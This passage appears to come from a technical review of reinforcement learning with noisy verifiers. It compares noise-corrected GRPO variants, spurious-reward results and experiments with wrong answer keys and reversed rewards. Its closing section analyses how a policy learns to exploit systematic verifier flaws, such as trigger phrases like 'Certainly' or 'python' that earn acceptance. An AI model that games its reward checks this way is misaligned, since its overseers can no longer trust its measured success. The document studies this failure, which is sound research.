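El Mansouri and colleagues' own algebra shows that GRPO cancels the surrogate, so the first two columns should be identical. They differ by −0.3, −3.7 and +0.8 points. Unless the two versions differed in some other way, the 3.7-point drop with the first reward model is run-to-run variation, though El Mansouri and colleagues interpret it as confirmation that the surrogate needs the variance adjustment. The drop is larger than the gain from √Z over no correction in any of the three rows (2.2, 2.7 and 2.8 points). The test set adds some uncertainty too, since an accuracy near 72% on 1,319 problems has a standard error of about 1.2 points.

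Some corrected runs also did better than training on clean rewards. Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with the correction at ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.2, against 65.7% with a perfect verifier. An unbiased corrected reward is noisier than the clean reward and can at best match it on average. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as regularization. The same result could occur if the clean run happened to turn out badly, and only repeated runs could distinguish between these explanations.

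### Whether the gains come from removing bias

The Dr. GRPO results raise a different problem. With one pair of rates for all prompts, the correction multiplies every advantage by the same 1/J. Written out with the KL penalty, the objective becomes

A/J − β·KL = (1/J)·(A − Jβ·KL)

where A stands for the reward part of the uncorrected objective. Up to an overall factor, the corrected run is an uncorrected run with a weaker penalty. At J = 0.7, the β of 0.01 becomes 0.007, and with AceMath-7B-RM it becomes 0.0059.

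The overall factor of 1/J would act as a higher learning rate under plain gradient descent. But El Mansouri and colleagues used AdamW, an optimizer that divides a running average of each parameter's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Multiplying every gradient by 1/J scales both quantities by the same amount, so the step hardly changes. Clipping probability ratios wouldn't change this, because scaling all the advantages of a fixed group scales its clipped objective by the same factor, as *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows for a related method.

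Two differences therefore remain between the corrected and uncorrected runs, and neither has much to do with bias. In the corrected runs, the penalty is weaker relative to the reward, and the cap on gradient length takes effect sooner because the gradients are larger. The obvious control is an uncorrected run with β and the cap both multiplied by J, which under AdamW should reproduce the corrected run almost exactly. El Mansouri and colleagues report no such run, and they used the same β and learning rate in both arms.

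It isn't clear that a weaker penalty explains the gains either. For Qwen3-0.6B, they grow steadily as J falls, from 0.7 points at J = 0.8 to 8.0 at J = 0.1. This fits a weaker penalty, because the change in the effective β grows too, but it would also fit a correction that works as intended. Under the idealised model of GRPO with a KL penalty, however, noise should do almost no harm at a β this small. And for Llama-3.2-1B, lowering the effective β from 0.01 to 0.008 went with a gain of 10 points, while lowering it from 0.01 to 0.001 went with a gain of fewer than 4. The published experiments aren't enough to establish why the corrected arm did better.

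Clipping complicates things further. In an additional test, El Mansouri and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B for only 50 updates with several clipping limits. The most common limits keep each probability ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 when they bind:

| ρ0, ρ1 | Without clipping | With common limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2 | 51.30 → 58.01 | 56.95 → 60.95 |
| 0.2, 0.3 | 47.04 → 52.78 | 53.79 → 58.81 |
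| 0.3, 0.4 | 41.77 → 47.40 | 48.52 → 56.18 |

The correction helped in both columns, so clipping does not replace it. But at the two higher noise levels, clipping alone did slightly better than the correction alone. The baseline in the main experiments used neither, while most practical training already uses clipping. With tighter clipping limits, the correction gained about a point at the two lower noise levels and lost 1.2 points at the highest.

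The choice of algorithm mattered about as much as the correction. With Llama3.1-8B-ORM as the verifier, Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% under uncorrected GRPO and 74.9% under corrected Dr. GRPO.

The results with the two maths reward models are another reason for caution. AceMath-7B-RM has the higher J, so theory predicts faster learning from it. In very large groups, this prediction holds for both GRPO and Dr. GRPO at every success probability. Yet without a correction, training with AceMath-7B-RM produced the worse model in all three comparisons: 70.9% against 72.6% and 52.5% against 64.0% under Dr. GRPO, and 72.4% against 76.5% under GRPO. With the correction, Llama-3.2-1B still did worse with AceMath-7B-RM, ending at 59.2% against 68.5% with the other reward model, although the surrogate built from AceMath-7B-RM should be unbiased and less noisy.

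The simplest explanation is that the estimated rates do not describe the errors that the reward models made during training. The researchers made the wrong answers for calibration by altering numbers in correct solutions, but a policy makes other kinds of mistakes. Under Dr. GRPO, using the wrong rates would matter little, because a wrong J only changes the common factor. This insensitivity makes the method safe to apply, but it also means that a gain is poor evidence that the rates were right.

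### The backward and forward corrections

Cai and colleagues proposed two corrections in October 2025, shortly before El Mansouri and colleagues. One of the two, the backward correction, converts the observed reward into one that gives an unbiased policy gradient. With two reward levels and known error rates, only one function of the verdict is unbiased, so the backward correction produces the same values as the surrogate reward.

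Their forward correction gives up the right size and asks only for the right direction. It weights each answer's ∇log π so that the average update points the same way as the clean gradient, and it needs only the false-negative rate. Weights of ρ1 for an accepted answer and ρ1 − 1 for a rejected one have this property. With ρ0 = 0.1 and ρ1 = 0.3, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7, and the averages are

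correct answers: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

wrong answers: 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.9 × 0.7 = −0.6

The gap is 0.6, which equals J. The forward version does not divide by J, so its weights never exceed 1 in absolute value, however poor the verifier. This would explain why Cai and colleagues found it more stable under heavy noise.

Both of these weights equal r̃ − (1 − ρ1), so they differ from the raw reward only by a constant, and the raw reward gives the same gap of J. The forward correction is therefore ordinary policy-gradient training with a baseline of 1 − ρ1, the acceptance rate of a policy that is always right. The backward correction uses a baseline of ρ0, the acceptance rate of a policy that is always wrong, and then divides by J. If training subtracts the group mean afterwards, both baselines cancel. The forward correction is then equivalent to using the raw reward, and the backward correction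 is equivalent to using the raw reward divided by J.

Gupta and Joshi report that the corrections come after group normalisation for this reason. Normalisation then does not remove the offset. Like any baseline, the offset leaves the average update unchanged but changes individual updates. A group in which the verifier rejects every answer normally contributes nothing to the update. If the offset gives each of those answers the same negative weight, they all become less likely and probability shifts to answers that the policy did not sample.

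For all of these methods, let u be the average weight an answer receives after an acceptance and v the average after a rejection, both averaged over the verdicts on the rest of the group. Correct answers then have an average weight of (1 − ρ1)·u + ρ1·v, and wrong ones of ρ0·u + (1 − ρ0)·v. The difference is J·(u − v), and the average update is this difference times the gradient of the success probability. For a given prompt, the formula that produces u and v, with or without √Z, therefore affects only the length of the average update and not its direction, as long as u is greater than v. This assumes that errors are random and independent between answers, and that the answers are sampled from the current policy.

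Egashira and colleagues briefly made the same observation about Cai and colleagues' results. They noted that noise had reduced accuracy and that the correction, which restored it, was effectively a change in learning rate. A larger step amplifies the noise as well as the signal, so this change helps only if the original learning rate was poorly suited to the noisy reward. A fair comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each arm.

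Cai and colleagues report that both corrections improved on uncorrected training across several models and maths benchmarks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the difference was largest when the verifier rejected correct answers in certain formats, with the forward correction scoring 31.2 and uncorrected training 20.4. With real verifiers, the gains over a rule-based reward ranged from 1.2 to 2.8 points. In these experiments, a small language model rechecked about a tenth of the rejected answers during training to estimate ρ1.

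The argument about direction does not apply to the format experiment, because errors that depend on format are systematic. But a single rate doesn't show which rejections were mistaken, so it isn't obvious why knowing the rate should help so much.

With uncorrected noise, Llama-3.2-3B also fell from 73.9 to 43.9 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions unrelated to its maths training. Slower learning cannot account for this drop, because a weaker signal alone would have left the score roughly unchanged. Erratic updates could have caused it, in which case a smaller step size might have been a better remedy than correcting the rewards.

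### An independent test

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the forward correction on a different kind of error. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems and replaced half of the answer keys with wrong answers the model itself had written. They gave the correction the true noise rates, so estimation errors could not reduce its performance.

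It and four other modifications of GRPO, including Dr. GRPO, performed about as well as plain GRPO on the same data. None of the five beat plain GRPO by more than 2% on every benchmark, and all of them scored 3.1% to 7.3% below GRPO trained on clean data. A correction that differs from the raw reward by a constant should do no better than this.

Zhu and Kang then studied human errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They checked 600 of its training examples by hand and had to correct 372. They trained models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and corrected versions. With plain GRPO, training on the original data led to accuracies 5.7% to 12.1% lower than training on the corrected data. With the forward correction, the shortfall was 5.1% to 16.3%, and on GPT-OSS-120B the forward correction did significantly worse than plain GRPO.

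### Rates that differ between prompts

A wrong answer key affects only its own prompt, so a single pair of error rates describes neither the prompts with wrong keys nor those with correct ones. Suppose half the keys are wrong, and on those prompts 40% of the policy's wrong answers match the key. Correct answers never match it, so ρ1 = 1, ρ0 = 0.4 and J = −0.4. On the other prompts, J = 1. If the policy succeeds equally often on both kinds of prompt, the pooled rates are ρ0 = 0.2 and ρ1 = 0.5, which give J = 0.3. A surrogate reward built from the pooled rates divides everything by 0.3, so on the prompts with wrong keys it still pushes the policy towards the wrong answer, more than three times as hard as the uncorrected reward does.

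Separate rates for each prompt would work better in principle. El Mansouri and colleagues' theory allows them, but the researchers use one pair of rates for all prompts in their experiments and leave the refinement to later work. The effect separate rates can have depends on the algorithm and the sign of J.

GRPO normalises each group separately, so if J is positive on every prompt, it cancels prompt-specific surrogates just as it cancels a common one. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* describes the same cancellation for another method that scales binary rewards differently on different prompts, and notes that the scaling survives if training only subtracts the mean. Under Dr. GRPO, prompt-specific rates therefore change how much each prompt counts. *CorrGRPO* points out that factors that differ between groups are not equivalent to a single change in the learning rate.

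For two prompts with J = 0.9 and J = 0.3, uncorrected Dr. GRPO produces gaps of 0.9 and 0.3 between correct and wrong answers. Dividing both by a common 0.6 gives 1.5 and 0.5, which leaves the ratio at three to one. Correcting with prompt-specific rates makes both gaps 1.

Equalizing the gaps increases variance. If the policy solves both prompts half the time and false positives and false negatives are equally common, the second prompt's surrogate has about nine times the variance of the first prompt's. A trainer with few rollouts might well prefer the raw reward, despite its unequal gaps, unless the verifier is least reliable on the problems that matter most.

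If J is negative on some prompts, knowing their rates would reverse the direction of training there, even under GRPO. This is the only case in which rates alone can change what the policy learns from a prompt with binary verdicts, but its use is limited. On the prompts with wrong keys, the surrogate is −1.5 for an answer that matches the key and 1 for every other answer, so the policy learns to avoid the key's answer but not to prefer the right answer over other wrong ones. Anyone who knows that J is negative on a prompt also knows that its key is bad, and could repair the key or drop the prompt.

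The correction would do more if its error rates depended on a feature of the answer. Suppose a checker makes no mistakes on plain numbers but rejects half of the correct answers written as fractions. The surrogate reward is then 2 for an accepted fraction and 1 for an accepted plain number. A group can contain both, so normalisation does not remove this difference, and the policy no longer has an incentive to avoid fractions. This correction requires knowing which feature causes the errors.

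### Model sizes

All the gains that El Mansouri and colleagues report come from models with at most four billion parameters. The gains they obtained with real reward models come from models with at most about one billion.

| Test | Correction | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Mansouri and colleagues, flipped verdicts | Surrogate, with √Z in GRPO | 0.6, 1, 1.7, 3 and 4 billion parameters | Gains in every comparison |
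| El Mansouri and colleagues, reward models | The same | 0.6 and 1 billion | Gains of 0.1 to 6.7 points |
| Cai and colleagues | Backward and forward | Several maths models, including one with 3 billion | Gains, 1.2 to 2.8 points with real verifiers |
| Zhu and Kang, wrong answer keys | Forward, with true rates | 7 billion | About level with GRPO |
| Zhu and Kang, database queries | Forward | 32 to 685 billion | No consistent gain, one clear loss |

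Model size and type of error changed together in these experiments, so the table can't show whether corrections stop working as models grow. The small models were mostly trained with random errors, or with real verifiers whose errors the researchers treated as random. The models with seven billion parameters or more were trained with wrong answer keys, which violate the method's assumptions at any model size. Zhu and Kang also trained the largest models differently, updating only a small set of added parameters and using only 600 examples. None of these researchers tested a correction for random errors on a model with more than seven billion parameters.

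The range of model families is also narrow. Gupta and Joshi counted 46 studies of verifier error that train a policy, and 44 of them use a Qwen model. This matters because the same noise can harm one model much more than another. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments on MATH, uncorrected training with ρ0 = 0.3 and ρ1 = 0.4 left Qwen3-4B 27 points below its clean result but Llama-3.2-3B only 0.2 points below, so a correction could recover almost nothing on Llama.

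## How much random noise language-model training has tolerated

Correcting noisy rewards can recover only the performance lost to noise, and estimates of that loss vary widely. One team reversed 40% of its rewards and lost less than four points of accuracy, while another measured a loss with only 10% of its answer keys wrong. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments introduced different kinds of error.

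### Reversing the rewards for whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B with PPO on 57,000 maths problems. They sampled four answers to each question and, with probability p, reversed the rewards of all four, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong ones earned 1. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85% with clean rewards and 72.02% with p = 0.4. At p = 0.5, where J = 0, training collapsed.

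A loss of 3.8 points is small for p = 0.4, where J is only 0.2. But the rise from 5% overstates how much reasoning the model learned. The grader checked only answers inside a box tag, and other researchers measured 41.6% for the same untrained model with a different prompt. Roughly half of the rise may therefore come from the model learning to format its answers correctly.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues stopped checking answers and instead rewarded the model with 0.025 for each use of any of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the model reasoned for so long that it ran out of space before answering. They concluded that training mostly activates reasoning habits from pretraining. If so, a high score on MATH-500 is weak evidence of how much the model learned from the verdicts. Still, the collapse at p = 0.5 suggests that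 the run at p = 0.4 did depend on its small surplus of correct verdicts.

They limited their claim to models that already reason well. Llama-3.1-8B did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards, and Gupta and Joshi note that it collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed. J is 0.4 at that rate, so according to the theory the model should only have learned more slowly.

### Gains from random and wrong rewards

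Two weeks later, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported large gains from rewards that carried no useful information. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, with GRPO for 300 steps. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 49.4% before training.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
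| Matching an answer labelled as wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Much of the gain came from the model writing Python code more often. Before this training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on coin-flip rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. The researchers could get much of the same benefit without any training by making each answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy by 15 points.

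Coin-flip rewards can favour some habits even though they give every answer an average advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues trace this effect to clipping. Suppose the clipping limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times a token's old probability. Once the probability rises past the upper limit, a positive advantage no longer pushes it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below the lower limit, a negative advantage no longer pushes it down, but a positive one still pushes it up. Random advantages therefore cancel inside the limits, but outside them they pull the probability back.

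This pull favours tokens that already have a high probability. A token with probability 0.9 can't reach the upper limit of 1.2 times that value, which is 1.08, because probabilities can't exceed 1, so clipping can only stop it from falling. A token with probability 0.01 can cross either limit, so clipping can also stop it from rising.

When the researchers removed clipping in three different ways, the steady gains disappeared, and performance rose or fell depending on the random seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its choices.

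The effect depends on the model. OLMo2 and Llama models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models clearly gained from every reward except the random one, which fits the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw at p = 0.5.

Contamination is another possible explanation, because a model that saw the test problems during pretraining may need little training to recall the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retested random, reversed and wrong-answer rewards to study this problem. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit both explanations. The rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and training on correct answers did clearly better.

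A gain over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that training tolerates noise. A better baseline is a run whose rewards don't depend on correctness.

### Wrong answer keys that were right

Zhu and Kang sampled 20 of the supposedly wrong answer keys in Shao and colleagues' data and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker did not recognise an equivalent answer written in a different form.

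They then re-checked the whole dataset:

1. GPT-5 Pro received each problem with its original key and listed all the correct answers.
2. A symbolic checker compared the supposedly wrong key with this list.
3. GPT-5 looked for matches that the symbolic checker had missed.
4. The researchers inspected 100 of GPT-5's verdicts, added any error patterns to its instructions, and ran it again with a fresh sample. The last sample contained no errors, which puts the error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence.

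This removed about 2,500 problems (16.4% of the data) and left 12,769. The pipeline may have missed some correct keys. If only 16.4% of the keys were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones about 1% of the time. Any correct keys still in the data would make the noise look less harmful than it is.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining wrong answer keys scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than it did with clean training, compared with a 5-point gap in Shao and colleagues' experiment. It also scored 10.0 points lower on the AIME competition and 8.5 points lower on the AMC competition, and did no better than a model rewarded for putting any answer in a box.

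The cleaned keys probably don't explain all of this reversal, because the box reward itself did better relative to clean training. On MATH-500, it ended 15.3 points below clean training in the earlier experiment and less than 9 points below in Zhu and Kang's.

Both teams' main findings can be true. On a single attempt, the model trained only on wrong keys still beat the untrained one, as Shao and colleagues had found. But Zhu and Kang also measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. With more than one attempt, the model trained on wrong keys scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained one. Training had made it more consistent on problems it could already solve but had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

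The researchers' training records suggest a reason. The wrong answer keys were the model's own mistakes, which it could easily reproduce, and its average reward was 149% higher than on clean data. J is negative on such prompts, so the model learned to repeat its mistakes, and its entropy fell faster than in clean training.

Random answer keys did more damage. When Zhu and Kang replaced each key with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. Unlike with coin-flip rewards, almost every answer fails against a random key, and an occasional wrong answer matches by accident. Zhu and Kang sampled answers in groups of 16, where GRPO gives the only matching answer in a group an advantage of 3.87, so these accidental matches may have caused the drop.

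Even replacing 10% of the keys with the model's mistakes lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points, and the drop grew with the share of wrong keys. Zhu and Kang object that Lv and colleagues' random reversals do not resemble the errors of a real rule-based verifier, which makes the same error each time it checks the same answer.

### Four ways to reverse a test result

In the most carefully repeated of these experiments, Plesner and colleagues varied how errors were grouped. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python tasks from MBPP, using GRPO with groups of 16 answers and no KL penalty. Each task has three unit tests, and the reward is the share of them that a program passes. An answer without a code block receives −0.25, which the noise never changes.

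With probability p, they reversed one of the following:

- the result of one test for one program
- all three results for one program
- one test's results for the whole group
- all results for the whole group

They drew new errors each time the model met a task. Most of their runs used whole-group reversals, with three to six random seeds at each noise level. They measured performance on 90 other tasks with the correct test results, averaging the evaluations at steps 239 and 259:

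| p | Runs | Mean late reward | Difference from clean in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 0.10 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 0.15 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 0.20 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 0.30 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 0.40 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
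| 0.50 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stays within one point up to 20% noise and reaches two points at 30%. However, the interval at 20% includes a loss of almost three points. The intervals cover only differences between seeds, so a different set of tasks could widen them. The drop is large from 40% noise onward, and at 50% the seeds differ so much that the interval includes impossible scores.

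**Why the signal survives.** Take a group with true rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, whose GRPO advantages are +1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. Reversing the whole group gives 0, 1, 1, 1. The standard deviation is the same and each reward lies equally far from the mean, but on the other side, so every advantage changes sign. This also works for partial credit, since replacing r with 1 − r reverses every difference between rewards. If A is the clean advantage, the average is

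(1 − p)·A + p·(−A) = (1 − 2p)·A

At p = 0.3, the average signal keeps 40% of its strength, and at p = 0.4 it keeps 20%. It always points in the right direction below p = 0.5. (The penalty for a missing code block changes the result slightly, and the equation describes the update only before clipping takes effect.)

The noise could also average out over repeated passes through the training set. At 48 tasks per step, the model goes through the set about 33 times in 260 steps, and a task with reversed rewards on one pass will usually have correct ones on the next. A wrong answer key, however, would be wrong on every pass, and Plesner and colleagues say their controlled experiments do not model such persistent errors.

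**Scattered errors cost more.** With p = 0.1, these were the best rewards on the validation tasks:

| What the noise reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors that affected the whole group lowered performance by at most 1.4 points, while errors that affected single programs lowered it by 3.0 to 4.6 points. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs, so the exact sizes of these drops are uncertain, but the pattern was the same in both models. Lv and colleagues had expected the opposite, and chose not to reverse the rewards of individual answers because they thought this would only slow convergence.

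All four kinds of noise have the same effect on an answer's average reward, so the difference must come from how GRPO compares answers within a group. Suppose each reward is 0 or 1, and 15 of 16 programs are correct. Without noise, the faulty program has an advantage of −3.87. Reversing the whole group's rewards 10% of the time weakens this to −3.10 on average. Reversing each reward independently at the same rate weakens it to −2.28, because the verifier also rejects some correct programs, which reduces the faulty program's penalty.

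If all 16 programs in a group are correct, reversing all their rewards together leaves the rewards equal and causes no update. If rewards are reversed independently, the group ends up with mixed rewards 81% of the time, and training then discourages some correct programs at random. Groups in which every program is correct become more common as the model improves.

Plesner and colleagues also ran 25 combinations of false-positive and false-negative rates. Each group's errors came from the two shared draws described earlier, which leave the advantages intact, reverse them all or erase them. Swapping the two rates doesn't change the probability of any of these outcomes, so a run with many false positives and few false negatives receives the same distribution of signals as a run with the rates swapped. The sweep therefore can't show which type of error harms training more.

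The sweep still shows how much results vary by chance. The two runs in each of its ten mirrored pairs should give equal results, but their best rewards differ by up to 2.6 points. A difference of this size between single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

The researchers tested other tasks and verifiers more briefly. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B peaked at 0.600 after clean training and 0.603 with 30% of groups reversed, in one run each. They also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted the test results. The best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then declined while the judge's scores kept rising. A judge's errors can depend on the answer, so this decline is only weak evidence about tolerance to random noise.

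### Whether more computation closes the gap

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, tested the prediction that noise only slows training. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, reversing each verdict independently. They tested every combination of six false-positive rates and six false-negative rates, from 0 to 0.5, with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 108 runs per model. Each run used one seed and one pass through the data.

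More rollouts improved accuracy at every noise level but left the gap in place. To summarise the results for the larger model, the researchers fitted this equation, where G is the number of rollouts:

accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.565ρ0 + 0.577ρ1 − 0.936ρ0² − 1.052ρ1² − 1.978ρ0ρ1 + 0.0344·log₂G

Each doubling of G adds 3.4 points. The equation has no term that combines G with the error rates, so this gain is the same at every noise level. The equation therefore could not show the gap closing as G increases.

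Further runs used equal error rates and 4 to 64 rollouts. The larger model did better with 30% noise and 64 rollouts than with clean rewards and 4 rollouts, and the same was true of the smaller model with 40% noise. Enough extra rollouts can therefore make up for noise, although the same number of rollouts with clean rewards would usually work better still.

The equation also has an unexpected pattern. Its coefficients are nearly those of a formula that depends only on ρ0 + ρ1, which is 1 − J:

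accuracy ≈ 0.508 + 0.57(1 − J) − 0.99(1 − J)² + 0.0344·log₂G

This agrees with the theory that J matters most. But the curve should not be taken literally, since it predicts that a verifier with a 20% rate of each kind of error beats a perfect one by 7 points. A parabola fitted to accuracy that stays nearly level and then drops can produce such a hump.

The researchers concluded that false negatives do more harm than false positives, but the fitted equations give this little support. For the larger model, the predicted effects of 30% false positives and 30% false negatives differ by less than a point. For the smaller model, false positives do more harm, with a predicted loss of 6 points at 30%, compared with 2 points for the same rate of false negatives. The theory would predict this for a weaker model, which fails more of the prompts. The paper also cites a sweep by Plesner and colleagues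 in support, but their revised analysis rules out using it this way.

The results also don't refute the prediction that noise only slows training. Under Rad and colleagues' equation, 30% noise of each kind means that prompts of medium difficulty need about two and a half times as many updates, but every run here made one pass through the data. The researchers stopped there because training rewards had levelled off. However, a noisy reward rises only J times as fast as true success, so at J = 0.4 an improvement of five points appears as two, and slow progress is easy to mistake for a plateau. Their learning curves show that noisy runs took considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy, but the researchers don't explore this trade-off.

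### Why the results differ

The losses below are relative to clean training in the same study:

| Study | Noise | Task and model | Training | Metric | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of questions with all rewards reversed | Maths, Qwen-2.5-7B | 150 steps | Peak accuracy | 3.8 |
| Shao and colleagues | Coin flips | Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 300 steps | Accuracy | 7.7 |
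| Zhu and Kang | All keys wrong | Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 600 steps | Accuracy | 9.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 30% of groups reversed | Python, Qwen3 8B | 260 steps | Late share of tests passed | 2.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 10% of single test results reversed | Python, Qwen3 8B | 260 steps | Best share of tests passed | 4.6 |
| Rad and colleagues | Single verdicts reversed, J = 0.3 | Python, Qwen2.5-3B | 1,410 updates | Problems solved | 4.8 to 6.2 |

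How much noise training tolerated depended mostly on the kind of noise. Models tolerated high error rates when the errors were drawn anew each time a prompt appeared and affected the whole group of answers to it. They tolerated less when errors were scattered among those answers. Wrong answer keys are a different problem because they repeat the same error on every pass through the data. The best comparison for a verifier is therefore the experiment whose errors most resemble its own. A test server that sometimes fails for a whole batch is closer to Plesner and colleagues' group noise, while a dataset with wrong answer keys is closer to Zhu and Kang's noise.

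The task matters because some gains don't require correct verdicts from the verifier. Qwen models can improve at maths by putting their answers in a box or writing more code. The Python experiments also have this problem, since the noise doesn't affect the penalty for a missing code block and models can learn formatting from it at any noise level.

Model family alone is a poor predictor of noise tolerance. Llama 3.1 8B tolerated less noise than Qwen in Lv and colleagues' maths runs, but El Mansouri and colleagues' MATH experiments showed the reverse. On MBPP, Llama 3.1 8B's peak scores under group noise ranged from 0.643 to 0.678, close to the 0.658 it reached without noise, though each noise level was run only once.

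The training budget decides how much of a slowdown appears as lost accuracy. Rad and colleagues' runs stopped while they were still improving, and at J = 0.3 they had lost 60% to 78% of the clean gain. Plesner and colleagues' runs at J = 0.4 were close to their plateau and had lost about 5%. (The first experiment also used scattered errors, so budget is only part of the difference.)

Noise can look more or less harmful than it is, depending on the metric. At 50% noise, Plesner and colleagues' runs had an average best reward of 0.599 but a late average of only 0.355, because some runs collapsed after their peak. At 40% noise, the chance of solving a task in one attempt fell from 0.814 to 0.756, while the chance of solving it in 16 attempts stayed at 0.894. By contrast, in Zhu and Kang's experiments with wrong answer keys, the trained model did better than its untrained version with one attempt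 but worse with several.

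## When errors follow a pattern the model can learn

When a verifier's errors are systematic, its error rates can change as training changes the model's answers. A confusion matrix measured before training describes only the verifier's errors on the answers the model was writing at that point.

### How a rate of 2% becomes 99%

Suppose a verifier's only flaw is that it accepts every answer that opens with a certain phrase. The policy uses the phrase in a share h of its answers and is correct with probability s, with or without the phrase. The verifier accepts a wrong answer only if it has the phrase, so ρ0 = h. It never rejects a correct answer, so ρ1 = 0.

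At h = 0.02, J is 0.98, and the surrogate reward is 1 for an accepted answer and −0.02 for a rejected one. This correctly averages 0 over all the policy's wrong answers, but a wrong answer with the phrase always gets 1, the same as a correct answer. The policy gradient requires the right average for each answer, not just for wrong answers as a group, so the surrogate is biased from the first update even though the 2% rate is exactly right.

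Whether the phrase spreads depends on how quickly the policy learns the task. The average observed reward is h + (1 − h)·s. Its slope is h(1 − h)(1 − s) in the log-odds of using the phrase and s(1 − s)(1 − h) in the log-odds of a correct answer. The first slope divided by the second is h/s, so the policy learns faster whichever is more common, the phrase or correct answers. (This assumes that both respond equally readily to training. Neither the surrogate nor GRPO's normalisation changes the ratio.)

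On a hard prompt with s = 0.01 at the start, the phrase wins:

| Share with the phrase (= ρ0) | True success | Average surrogate built on ρ0 = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1.7% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.2% | 0.90 |
| 99% | 2.3% | 0.99 |

The surrogate was an accurate estimate of success at first, but by the end the reward came almost entirely from the phrase. The same verifier does little harm on a prompt with s = 0.3, where the phrase spreads only from 2% to 2.4% of answers by the time success reaches 99%. A real model may do worse, because the phrase earns a reward on every prompt, while each kind of problem needs its own skill.

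Updating the error rates during training doesn't solve the problem. At h = 0.9, J is 0.1, and the surrogate becomes 1 for an accepted answer and −9 for a rejected one. Its average again equals the true success rate, so the designer can measure progress accurately. But adding the phrase to a wrong answer now raises its reward by 10 instead of about 1, and under Dr. GRPO the policy adopts the phrase faster. Under GRPO, the change cancels out. Gupta and Joshi found no test of the forward correction or of noise-corrected GRPO against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

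### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues added several kinds of error to a verifier on a task where they knew the correct verdicts. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two base models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and got similar results with Dr. GRPO. The models learned only from the verifier's reward, but the researchers also recorded the oracle reward, which a perfect verifier would have given the same answers. The oracle reward started at about 0.2 and reached about 0.9 when the verifier had no added errors.

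After training, the models solved these percentages of 500 new problems on a single attempt:

| Error built into the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects correct answers without that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
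| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

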